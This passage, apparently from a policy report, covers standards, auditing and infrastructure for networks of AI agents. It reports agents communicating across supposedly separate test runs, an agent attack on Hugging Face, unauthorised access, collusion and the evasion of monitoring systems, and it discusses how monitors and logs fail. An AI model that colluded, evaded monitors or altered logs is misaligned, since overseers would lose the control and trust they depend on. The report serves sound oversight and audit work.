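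NIST's later work has been more concrete about incidents. In May it held a workshop on managing AI incidents, and in July it opened a programme that tests models on data withheld from developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In October, NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for artificial intelligence, and does not imply that the systems exceed human ability.

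These practices define an incident as one or more agents taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's controls. The July attack on Hugging Face would have met this definition. The practices also cover systems that contain several sub-agents and software that coordinates them.

Price collusion among three repair shops' agents would not, because each agent would be following its owner's instructions and breaking none of its controls. The practices therefore suit the singular setting, in which one operator can set the controls for every agent and notice when an agent breaks them. They offer much less to a federated marketplace where the harm comes from permitted actions. They are also mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may apply to companies that deploy such agents.

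### Identity work at the ITU

The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, also writes technical standards. Its security group, Study Group 17, increased its work items on agents from eight to 25 in a year, according to Biometric Update. A work item is a project that may lead to a standard, so the figure counts projects started rather than standards ready to use.

In July 2026 the ITU created a focus group on trust and identity for humans and agents. IT-Online's *New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity* (2026) lists the group's planned work, which includes shared definitions, ways for agents to find and authenticate one another, and benchmarks for continuously assessing agents. The group set its first meeting for 30 November, nearly five months after the launch, and its second for January 2027.

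This work covers interaction, but mostly between two parties deciding whether to trust each other. If the repair shops' agents could prove their identities, the insurer could refuse an impostor and trace a suspicious bid, but the three genuine shops could still keep their prices high. A benchmark that assesses each agent separately would have the same limit, although the group has not yet settled what its benchmarks will measure.

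Study Group 17 would also have to take up the focus group's documents before they could become formal standards. The ITU notes that a focus group's technical reports and specifications are not ITU Recommendations, its name for the standards it approves. The advantage of this extra step is that many countries can take part in the decision. Biometric Update reports that 29 of the 42 national delegations at the group's June meeting came from countries that borrow from or receive aid through the World Bank.

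### The calendar

The table shows when a standard on networks of agents would be finished if a committee had approved the project in February 2026, when NIST launched its initiative. It compares ISO's three timetables, and the 41 months that EN 18286 took from request to citation, with the EU's new dates for high-risk systems.

| Length of project | End date | Compared with 2 December 2027 | Compared with 2 August 2028 |
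|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | August 2027 | About 4 months before | About 12 months before |
| 24 months | February 2028 | About 2 months after | About 6 months before |
| 36 months | February 2029 | About 14 months after | About 6 months after |
| 41 months | July 2029 | About 19 months after | About 11 months after |

Only the 18-month project would meet both dates. A 36-month project approved in January 2027 would end in January 2030. The high-risk duties don't depend on a standard for networks, so they would apply even if the standard missed the dates. Companies would then have to decide for themselves how to handle interactions between agents, and auditors would have no agreed criteria for checking those decisions.

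The technology can also change during a long project. MCP's maintainers released versions in March 2025, November 2025 and July 2026, so a 36-month project could see at least four more at that pace. A committee that specified the exact fields of an MCP message in the first year might publish a standard for software that developers had stopped using. A safer standard would specify what an investigator must be able to establish from a log, such as which agent approved a payment and on whose authority, and leave the message format to the protocol.

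### Faster routes and their price

ISO already has two shorter routes for subjects that are changing quickly. A Technical Specification needs approval from the responsible committee, but not the full enquiry among all national bodies. A Publicly Available Specification needs only a simple majority of the committee's voting members, and ISO must replace or withdraw it after six years at most. Companies get a common text sooner, but fewer countries have agreed to it. A later standard may also contradict it, so a repair shop that adopts an interim log format may have to pay for a second conversion.

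Governments can also issue their own substitutes for late standards. In April 2025 a Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the Commission might use temporary alternatives if the AI standards were delayed. But Mondaq's account of the postponement lists delays to the standards, to other guidance, and to common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can issue itself. A substitute needs many of the same experts and decisions about content, so a government that starts one only after the main standard is delayed may also finish late.

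A code of practice can be quicker because it doesn't need a series of national ballots. The EU's code for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, took a little over nine months to draft, from September 2024 to July 2025. The NIST practices appeared five months after the workshop on incidents and three months after the attack on Hugging Face. Both are voluntary, and the EU code does not give companies the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does. Speed also depends on who takes part. Members of one NIST consortium task group commented on the NIST practices, which is a far smaller process than consulting national bodies in dozens of countries.

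Versioning lets standard-setters publish an imperfect text and correct it on a schedule. CEN and CENELEC are in effect doing this when they defer comments on a draft to the next version. But versioning makes a standard less stable, and users must adapt to each revision. In the earlier repair marketplace example, adding one missing field to the log format cost 1,000 shops $300 each. Three such revisions would cost $900,000, more than the $760,000 the operator saved by setting the format early. The operator could reduce the cost by combining changes into one yearly version and making new fields optional, so that older software still works. A certificate would also have to name the version it covers.

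Review dates are a weaker safeguard. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years. At its recent pace, MCP could go through seven more versions in that time. A committee can choose an earlier date, but the old text normally stays in force until someone agrees to change it. This stability suits a log format, because shops need to know that the software they buy today will still be acceptable in two years.

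Under an expiry clause, a rule lapses unless someone renews it. This suits a numerical limit that rests on little evidence. The marketplace's rule that a person must approve daily price rises above 5% could expire after a year unless the logs supported keeping it. A useful protection could disappear if the members can't agree on a replacement. The operator can reduce that risk by starting the review several months before the expiry date, when the logs already cover at least one hailstorm.

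## How can interactions between agents be audited?

A standard for logs or price limits does little until somebody can examine a network and report what they find. An audit can have six steps, the first before any agents interact and the last after something has gone wrong, though none of them finds every emergent harm.

| Step | Harms it can find | Harms it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Set the boundary | Unplanned links, such as a shared file or a visiting agent | Anything that depends on agents outside the boundary |
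| Test single agents | False reports, misuse of tools, readiness to pass on errors | Collusion and division of labour |
| Simulate the group | Collusion, cascades and overuse of a shared resource | Rare failures, and reactions of agents the simulation leaves out |
| Release in stages | Problems with real counterparties or a growing network | Faults that strike on very few days |
| Monitor | Sudden changes in prices, messages or permissions | Harm that builds up from permitted actions, if alarms check one action at a time |
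| Reconstruct an incident | The steps behind a known harm | Harm that nobody noticed and steps that nobody recorded |

### Deciding what belongs to the system

An auditor can start from an important outcome, such as a payment to a repair shop, and work backwards through everything that could have changed it. For the insurer, that includes the payment agent, the assessment agent, the claim file that both edit, the shop's bid and any web page the agents consulted. It also includes material left by agents that have stopped running, since agents in AISI's tests reused such material.

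Reid and colleagues advise organisations to identify where their control ends. The auditor can list the insurer's own agents and the marketplace's members, but has to treat unknown sellers on the open web as part of the agents' environment. The audit could then support a claim such as "the purchasing agent stayed within its spending limit when it dealt with these twelve kinds of seller", but not a claim about how the sellers treat one another.

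Any list also goes out of date. Suppose 5% of a marketplace's agents leave at random each week and new ones replace them. After twelve weeks, 54% of the original agents remain but only 29% of the original pairs, because a pair remains only if both agents stay. Findings about how particular agents behave together therefore go out of date sooner than findings about each agent alone.

### What single-agent tests can contribute

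Testing one agent at a time takes few resources, and a scripted partner makes the tests more useful. An auditor could send the insurer's assessment agent a series of false damage reports and count how many it passes on. In the earlier cascade example, errors could keep spreading once each reader accepted more than 10% of them. Measuring an acceptance rate near 10% to within two percentage points takes about 900 trials. If the auditor also knows how many agents read each output, they can make an early estimate of whether one error could become many.

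That estimate can fail if agents behave differently in a group. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that widespread use can produce a "collective capability" that nobody can predict from tests of the model. Their position paper supports this point by argument rather than with its own experiment, but the way OpenAI's agents divided up their attack in July fits the argument well.

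Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI write that people can cheaply connect new tools and control software to a model after its release. The developer can't foresee every combination, so an auditor should test the agent as its owner has assembled it, with its real tools and permissions, rather than rely on the developer's tests of the bare model.

### Simulating the whole group

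Exhaustive testing is impractical even for a network of moderate size. A thousand agents form 499,500 possible pairs (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2). At one minute per pair, testing them one after another would take 347 days. Testing pairs would still miss collusion among three sellers, and there are about 166 million possible groups of three agents.

There are fewer combinations to test if many agents are copies. If the thousand agents come in only ten kinds, each with its own model, instructions and tools, there are 55 pairs of kinds, counting each kind paired with itself. But 55 tests are a minimum, because copies can diverge as they build up different memories, and some harms depend on how many agents of each kind take part.

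Testers therefore run a sample of situations and estimate how often the network fails. Suppose they run 300 independent simulations of the complete marketplace and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

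A bound of 1% may not be low enough. If each run represents a day of trading, a failure rate just below the bound would mean three or four failures a year. A handful of runs can rule out little. Huang and colleagues saw no collusion in one set of five runs, but by the same calculation, the true rate could have been as high as 45%.

The bound also depends on the runs being independent. If the testers simulate 30 different storms ten times each, and every repeat of a storm turns out the same, they have only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is 9.5%. Even 300 independent runs cover only the conditions the testers simulated. A new model, a different mix of shops or an unfamiliar kind of fraud could lead to a much higher failure rate.

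Evaluators have similar doubts about their own results. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results apply outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, calls the situation "a mess" and says that moving from testing a model to testing a system, and then multiple agents, adds sources of variation at each step.

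Varying the test set-up can reduce the problem. Zhang and colleagues varied the size of their simulated market, and Hansen and Lee varied the colours of their trading signals. Each change revealed a weakness that a single set-up could have hidden. Testers of the repair marketplace could likewise vary the number of shops and the wording of the claims forms.

To test for collusion, the testers also need a competitive price for comparison. They could first run the market with simple programs that bid their cost plus a small fixed margin, and then replace the programs with the shops' agents. If prices rise, the testers could add a scripted seller that undercuts the agents and see whether the agents retaliate until it stops undercutting them.

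When an agent's counterparties are unknown, testers need stand-ins for them. The testers might create honest, careless and dishonest sellers, build each type on several models, and let some of them exchange messages. If the insurer's agent fails against a stand-in, the insurer has a specific weakness to fix. If it passes, the insurer knows only that the agent can handle the behaviour the testers thought of.

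### Releasing in stages and monitoring

A staged release brings in real counterparties while limiting the damage they can do. The marketplace operator might start with 50 agents and a low spending cap, and raise both only after checking the results. A first stage without problems is weak evidence about the full network, because going from 50 agents to 1,000 multiplies the number of possible pairs by about 408, so the operator should repeat its checks at each stage.

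Collusion could go unnoticed at every stage unless the operator keeps a comparison group. For example, the operator might let agents bid in half of its postcodes, chosen at random, while people continue to quote in the rest. A rise in repair prices only where agents bid would be a warning sign but not proof of collusion, since the agents might estimate repair costs differently.

Most trials are far too short to detect rare faults reliably. The agents in the earlier fleet all failed together on 1% of days, so a trial would have to last 299 days to have a 95% chance of including at least one such day. Few companies would wait that long, so the operator also needs to monitor the network after full release.

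Reading a random sample of logs is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic found six runs with unauthorised access among 141,006. An auditor who chose 300 of those runs at random would have had about a 1.3% chance of picking any of the six. Automatic alarms can cover every run, but their designers must choose what triggers them. For a network, useful signals include messages over a channel that nobody planned, a rising share of work that traces back to one agent, and prices that rise together while costs stay flat.

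Agents may also be able to evade the alarms. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and that a METR employee and one from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. They found several new vulnerabilities in each exercise. In October METR recommended treating the tools that record and display agents' behaviour as critical to security, because AI systems could start covering up evidence of misbehaviour. Agents should therefore be unable to edit the logs that their auditors read.

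### Reconstructing what happened

After an incident, an auditor depends on whatever evidence has survived. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five dimensions that this evidence has to cover. The right-hand column of the table applies them to the door repair that the insurer overpaid for.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The photograph, the word "dented", the shop's quote and the amount paid |
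| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Earlier attempts, refusals, retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply with the rules? | Every detail that a rule refers to, such as who approved the payment |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from the customer through each agent to the bank |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Protection that makes later changes visible |

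A long log can still fail on any of these. Suppose the insurer requires a person to approve payments above $500, but its software never records approvals. Even with a million log entries, the auditor couldn't tell whether anyone broke the rule. Nian and colleagues therefore allow three results for each rule: comply, violate or undecidable. They prove that leaving out one required field makes every rule that depends on it undecidable. The proof is simple, as they acknowledge, but it supports basing log standards on what an investigator must be able to establish.

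Missing entries cause a similar difficulty. If a log contains no approval for a payment, the auditor can't tell whether nobody approved it or nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the beginning and end of each phase, though they consider the measurement problem unsolved.

The integrity of a record of agent interactions can be graded on four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry without detection. At the second, the system allows only additions. At the third, mathematical fingerprints link the entries, so altering one breaks the links after it. At the highest, digital signatures let an outsider verify the record without relying on the system that produced it.

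Some emergent harms would go undetected even with a perfect score on all five dimensions. Nian and colleagues concentrate on rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool needs prior approval", but colluding sellers could comply with all of them. The audit records would help an economist compare bids with costs, but the auditor would need a separate criterion for judging the market as a whole. When a harm comes from joint behaviour, Nian and colleagues would trace the part of the network that produced it instead of a single chain of delegation, but this would not settle how to divide the blame.

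The paper groups the available mechanisms into detection, enforcement and recovery. No single class covers all five dimensions, because each uses the information available at a different time.

**Detect** means inspecting code and settings before deployment. Nian and colleagues report that a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings. The scanner rated 269 of them critical, and 64% of all findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These findings are security weaknesses and don't directly measure auditability. Only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and six projects can't represent every agent in use. The scan is still good evidence that an auditor shouldn't assume an agent's tools will leave trustworthy records.

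**Enforce** means checking each action just before the agent carries it out and recording the decision. Aegis, a program that does this, blocked all 48 attacks researchers prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless tool calls. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the one to thirty seconds a model typically takes to respond. It also signed and linked its records, which gives them the highest level of integrity.

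The low delay addresses a common worry about overhead, but reviewing false alarms could be a bigger burden. If 1,000 agents each made 100 harmless tool calls a day, a false alarm rate of 1.2% would produce 1,200 false alarms a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 40 hours of work a day. Aegis caught all 48 attacks in the test, but its true miss rate could be as high as 6% even if those attacks were a random sample of real ones, which they were not. Aegis also records which agent took an action more reliably than it records the chain of delegation behind that action.

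**Recover** means reconstructing events from incomplete evidence. One experimental method slightly changes an agent's choice of words so that an auditor with the right key can later work out which agent wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harsher test with all agent identifiers removed, agent-level attribution fell to between 22% and 24%, compared with at most about 4% for the alternative methods. That level of accuracy might give an investigator a lead, but it is far too low to settle who should pay. The method also works only if someone builds in the signal beforehand, which a dishonest seller on the open web would have no reason to do.

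Good records can also be too long for people to read. METR's team used AI readers for most of the Hugging Face transcripts. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the AI readers' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He also said that investigators lack good ways to oversee what many agents do together. Auditors who use AI readers should therefore check a sample by hand and publish the error rate.

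### What outside assessors need

An outside assessor of OpenAI's test in July would have needed the agents' messages, the design of the shared service and a way to rerun the test, not just a polished summary. On 14 October 2026, METR proposed a way to assess alignment, meaning whether AI systems act as their developers intend. The proposal aims to establish the worst outcomes that a developer's agents could plausibly cause. According to Mother Jones, METR wants assessors ideally to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including access to the training code and the company's simulation tools.

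In a network audit, assessors with such access could search the infrastructure code for channels between agents that the company believes are separate. They could also use the simulation tools to rerun an incident without one channel or agent and see whether the outcome changes.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that access achieves little if assessors have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo, which tests AI models for covert misbehaviour, proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. For a network, a suitable claim might be "agents in separate test runs cannot exchange messages". That claim would have been false for OpenAI after 26 May, and an assessor could have disproved it by finding a single note.

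In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to embed outside evaluators with access like that of employees, but the two companies have carried out the promise differently.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk teams have. METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* calls this the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

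METR's earlier, lighter review at Anthropic, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on the company's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it made no redactions. Reviewers who see only a company's report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't discover a message board that the company left out.

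OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the September pledge. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), with access to saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and the output of monitoring systems. A training run is a sensible place to look for unplanned cooperation, given the notes that OpenAI's agents left in May. But OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed.

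Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, including one about whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. None of the four claims is specifically about agents acting together, so even a favourable result would leave most of this section's harms unexamined.

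### Is access to one developer enough?

An assessor inside one company can test whether that company's agents form unplanned communication channels, share a flaw or help each other cheat. The findings matter to other organisations too, because thousands of businesses may run agents on the same model.

An assessor who tests one developer's agents only with each other can't learn how they would respond to another developer's agents. Suppose one developer's agent treats any confident message as an instruction, and another's writes confident messages. Each might behave well with copies of itself, and the problem would appear only when the two interacted. The driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues had this structure.

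Assessing more developers helps only partly if each is assessed separately. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether internal AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, the assessment involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An assessor who assesses four developers in turn can compare their safeguards, but interactions between agents from any of the six possible pairs of developers remain untested unless somebody runs those agents together.

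An assessor can run such a test on publicly sold models without anyone's permission. Testing unreleased models would require a neutral host, so that each developer could provide access to its model without revealing it to the others. Developers also lack some of the evidence. The repair marketplace's operator knows which bids won and at what price, while the developers may see only fragments of those deals. An auditor looking for collusion among shops would probably learn more from the operator's records than from six months at one developer.

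### Cost, confidentiality and independence

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a team of that size to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. More money won't quickly solve the staffing shortage. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, Business Standard reports.

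Auditors can reduce their work by changing what each audit covers. In its *June 2026 progress report*, METR argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising for risks from misaligned AI than assessments of one model at its release. Marketplace operators can also split the cost of testing among their member shops. If a group test costs $300,000, an operator with 1,000 shops could charge each of them $300, while a single shop could not afford its own test. Neither measure increases the number of qualified auditors, so they should start with networks that can cause serious damage.

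Developers have legitimate secrets, so assessors may have to withhold the evidence that matters most. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whereas press reports of the embedding agreement described a right to redact only limited categories. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

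That arrangement lets readers know how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't check the reasoning. A second assessor with the same access could check it without publishing the secrets. In a marketplace, giving every shop a detailed account of its rivals' bids could help the shops coordinate prices. The auditor should therefore publish totals, after a delay, and keep individual bids confidential.

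**Independence.** Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. AI assessors can face similar pressure from repeat contracts, shares or the prospect of a job. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

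A company that controls an auditor's access can compromise the audit even if it doesn't pay the auditor. OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo Research speaks to, according to Mother Jones. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who fear dismissal are less likely to tell evaluators about an alarming log.

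Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Pooled funding could further reduce the pressure to please that company. Koivula and Tlaie point to Germany's TÜV inspection associations, which began after a brewery boiler exploded in 1865. More than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The owners still paid for their own inspections, but no single client controlled the association's income. Because the association also insured the boilers, it had a reason to find faults.

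Even a well-funded, independent auditor with full access needs something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly test, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control. Her objection is stronger against certifying a network as "safe" than against narrower audits. An auditor can already check whether agents can exchange messages across a supposed barrier, whether every large payment has a recorded approver, and whether two companies' logs of the same deal agree.

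## Which technical measures have to be built in early?

An auditor can check whether two companies' logs of a deal agree only if both logs identify the deal in the same way. If neither company recorded a shared number at the time, nobody can reliably add one later. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) catalogues measures of this kind, which sit outside the agents and shape how they deal with others. It compares training an agent to behave well with teaching people to drive, and agent infrastructure with traffic lights and speed cameras. Some of these measures help the first company that installs them, but others do little until most of a network has them, so those need a common standard earlier.

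### One headlamp, two companies

Suppose the insurer's purchasing agent buys a headlamp for a hail-damaged car from a parts dealer's agent, for $420.

The purchasing agent searches a registry, a directory of agents and what they offer, and finds the dealer's agent card. An impostor could copy the card and change only the address to misdirect orders. To prevent this, the dealer signs the card with a secret key. The insurer's software checks the signature against a public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the card. Ghumare points out that a valid signature shows only that the card has not been altered. The insurer still has to decide whether to trust the company behind the key.

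An agent ID helps with that decision. Chan and colleagues would give an ID to each running copy of an agent, because two copies can have different users and permissions. To bind the ID to a responsible party, somebody verifies the identity of a person or company, as a bank does before opening an account, and then links that identity to the agent. The ID can work like a car's licence plate, which anyone can read but only some people can trace to the owner. If the purchasing agent starts a helper to compare prices, the helper's ID can point back to the purchasing agent.

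The insurer also gives its agent an access token, a string of characters that proves permission without revealing a password. The token allows one order of up to $500 from this dealer and expires after an hour. If the agent delegates part of the job, it should pass on a token with the same limits or tighter ones.

Both companies then log the order under the same transaction number. To make later changes visible, each company's software computes a fingerprint of every log entry and copies it into the next entry. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if any character in the entry changes. If the dealer altered the price in entry 500, that entry would no longer match the fingerprint stored in entry 501. The dealer could hide this by recomputing every later fingerprint, unless the two companies exchange their latest fingerprints with each message, which gives the insurer a copy that the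 dealer can't change. They could also deposit fingerprints with the marketplace operator, in case both companies agreed to falsify their logs. These measures can't show whether an entry was true when the company first wrote it.

Suppose the dealer's agent places the order in its own stock system through MCP, and the connection breaks before the confirmation arrives. Under the July changes listed by Model Context Protocol (2026), software that loses a response this way must resend the request under a new request number. Unless the stock system recognises the repeat, the dealer ships two headlamps and bills the insurer $840. The insurer's payment system compares the bill with the $500 permission, refuses the second charge and halts orders from this dealer until a person has checked what happened.

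A rate limit would matter more if the fault repeated the order every second. The dealer's system would then accept 3,600 orders an hour, worth about $1.5 million. A limit of five orders a minute would reduce that to 300 orders worth $126,000. This would only slow the damage, whereas an automatic halt after the second identical order would stop it.

Finally, the dealer reverses the duplicate order. It adds a cancellation to its log and leaves the original entry in place, so an auditor can see both.

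| Step | Record it leaves | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Registry search | A copy of the dealer's card and the result of the signature check | Insurer |
| Identification | Both agents' IDs and the name of whoever verified their owners | Both companies |
| Permission | Who issued the token, its limit and its expiry time | Insurer |
| Order | The transaction number and the other company's latest fingerprint | Both companies |
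| Halt | The refused charge, the rule that triggered the halt and who lifted it | Insurer |
| Reversal | A cancellation that refers to the duplicate order | Both companies |

### Measures that work for one company

Chan and colleagues separate infrastructure that needs wide adoption from infrastructure that doesn't. An agent ID is useful only if other parties can recognise it, and a communication protocol only if both sides use it. By contrast, a company benefits immediately from being able to reverse its own agents' mistakes and from an oversight layer, which is software that flags an agent's actions and lets a person or program reject them.

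The difference is large when few companies have adopted a measure. If a share *s* of companies has adopted it and companies deal with one another at random, both sides of a deal recognise a common ID with probability *s*², and a log trail through four companies is complete with probability *s*⁴.

| Share of companies that adopt | Companies with working oversight layers | Deals in which both sides recognise the ID | Complete trails through four companies |
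|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 66% |

Real companies don't choose their trading partners at random. The operator of the repair marketplace can require every member to have an ID, which would bring coverage within the marketplace to 100% on the first day. This makes IDs much easier to introduce in a federated marketplace than on the open web.

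An organization can carry out only part of some measures by itself. The insurer can restore its own database, but it needs the dealer or a bank to get money back. Chan and colleagues expect some merchants to resist, because demand is harder to predict when customers can easily reverse orders. Easy reversal also gives developers and users less reason to supervise their agents, since someone else bears part of the loss from a mistake. Chan and colleagues suggest treating reversal like insurance, with users paying premiums or a share of each loss.

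Rate limits have a similar weakness. The dealer can limit total orders today, but a limit per customer fails if one person can pose as a thousand customers. Chan and colleagues cite the case of someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from many fake accounts. An ID bound to a verified person or company would make it harder for one person to pose as many.

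To halt agents without halting people, the dealer has to be able to tell them apart. One solution is an agent channel, a separate route into a service for agents' traffic. The dealer could close it while a malicious message was spreading between agents and keep its website open for people. In 2025 Chan and colleagues thought agents would choose such channels because websites built for people were hard for them to use. They warned that this incentive could disappear as agents improved, which would make building the channels time-sensitive. OpenClaw agents were already checking in for flights by early 2026, so some of that opportunity may have passed.

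These dependencies suggest that companies and standards bodies should work in opposite orders. A company with a small budget should start with oversight, halts and reversal of its own agents' actions, because these work before anyone else has acted. Standards bodies should start with IDs and shared transaction numbers, because no company can get the benefits alone and because linked logs, limits per customer and targeted halts all build on them. This ordering goes further than Chan and colleagues, who set out the considerations but take no position on priorities.

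One reason to keep the first standard small is that a poor one can be hard to replace. The protocol that directs traffic between internet providers originally had no way to verify a claimed route, and providers have been slow to secure it. In 2008 a Pakistani provider that was trying to block YouTube at home accidentally announced a false route and took the site down worldwide. An early agent standard could therefore cover only the format of an ID, a way to check it and a transaction number. Each operator could keep setting its own order limits and refund periods, which are easier to change later.

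The first IDs should also carry few claims about quality. Chan and colleagues recall TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, presumably because sites with something to hide had more reason to want the seal. A "safe agent" badge could attract untrustworthy applicants for the same reason. A statement that a named company pays for an agent is much easier to check.

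NIST has also begun with identity and permissions. Bucknall and colleagues list a concept paper on adopting "Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization" among the first results of NIST's agent initiative. A concept paper sets no requirements, so auditors can't yet assess systems against it.

### What MCP and A2A leave optional

The two main protocols already contain parts of this system, though a developer can comply with them and still leave large gaps.

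Neither protocol requires an agent to name a responsible person or company. An MCP request carries the name and version of the software that sent it. In an example from Model Context Protocol, these are "my-app" and "1.0", which any program could copy. An A2A card must give the agent's name, skills and addresses. But according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the provider field and the signature are optional. The dealer could therefore publish a valid card that doesn't say who runs the agent.

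Permissions have stricter rules, although Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes the authorisation system optional. A server that supports it must check that each token was issued for that server, and must not accept or pass on any others. If the insurer's agent sent the dealer a token meant for the insurer's bank, the dealer's server would have to reject it. This rule helps prevent the confused deputy problem, in which one system misuses authority that came from another.

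The same specification recommends, but doesn't require, that software request only the permissions it needs. Its examples are simple, such as permission to read or write files, and servers determine which ones to request. A permission to spend "up to $500 on one headlamp" would work only if the insurer and the dealer had agreed on how to express it.

A2A relies more on arrangements outside the protocol. In a guide to an earlier version, Red Hat (2025) explains that the receiving agent's server must check the credentials on every request, but the companies obtain those credentials separately. Version 1.0 adds a way to pause a task until a credential or a person's approval is provided. If the price of the headlamp rose to $520, the dealer's agent could pause the task, and the purchasing agent could pass the request for approval to its manager. Ghumare stresses that pausing a task doesn't grant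 permission, and that a credential given during one pause doesn't automatically cover later messages. Payment takes place outside A2A.

In July, Model Context Protocol (2026) deprecated the protocol's own logging feature and referred developers to OpenTelemetry, a set of open tools for recording what software does. The old feature will keep working for at least twelve months. A commentary from the Agentic AI Foundation welcomes the change as a narrowing of the protocol's responsibilities.

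The July version also standardized the names of the fields that carry a trace number from one system to the next. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that one trace can now follow a request from the user's application through an MCP server to whatever the server calls. This provides much of what is needed for a shared transaction number. But developers designed traces for finding faults, not for resolving disputes, and a trace number doesn't stop a company from editing its own records.

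Agentic Portal's *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* says that both sides of an A2A exchange "should" take part in tracing and log the task ID. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that real-world use will need fuller audit trails than A2A guarantees, because A2A agents need not reveal their plans or tools.

Registries are even less developed. Ghumare reports that A2A has no standard registry, so companies build or buy their own. MCP has an official one, but Bucknall and colleagues found that its maintainers had postponed scanning the tools' source code. Bucknall and colleagues also describe an unofficial email tool that gained trust over 15 versions before its developer added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. A registry that checked only the first version would have approved this tool, so registries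 need to check each new version too.

The July version of MCP makes rate limits noticeably easier to apply. Each web request must now include the tool's name in its header, the part that network equipment reads first, so a company can count and limit calls to its ordering tool without opening every message.

Leaving so much optional isn't necessarily a mistake. There is little reason to verify who owns a calendar tool on someone's own laptop. The marketplace operator can also make the optional parts compulsory for its members without waiting for the protocols to change, for example by refusing unsigned cards and orders without a trace number.

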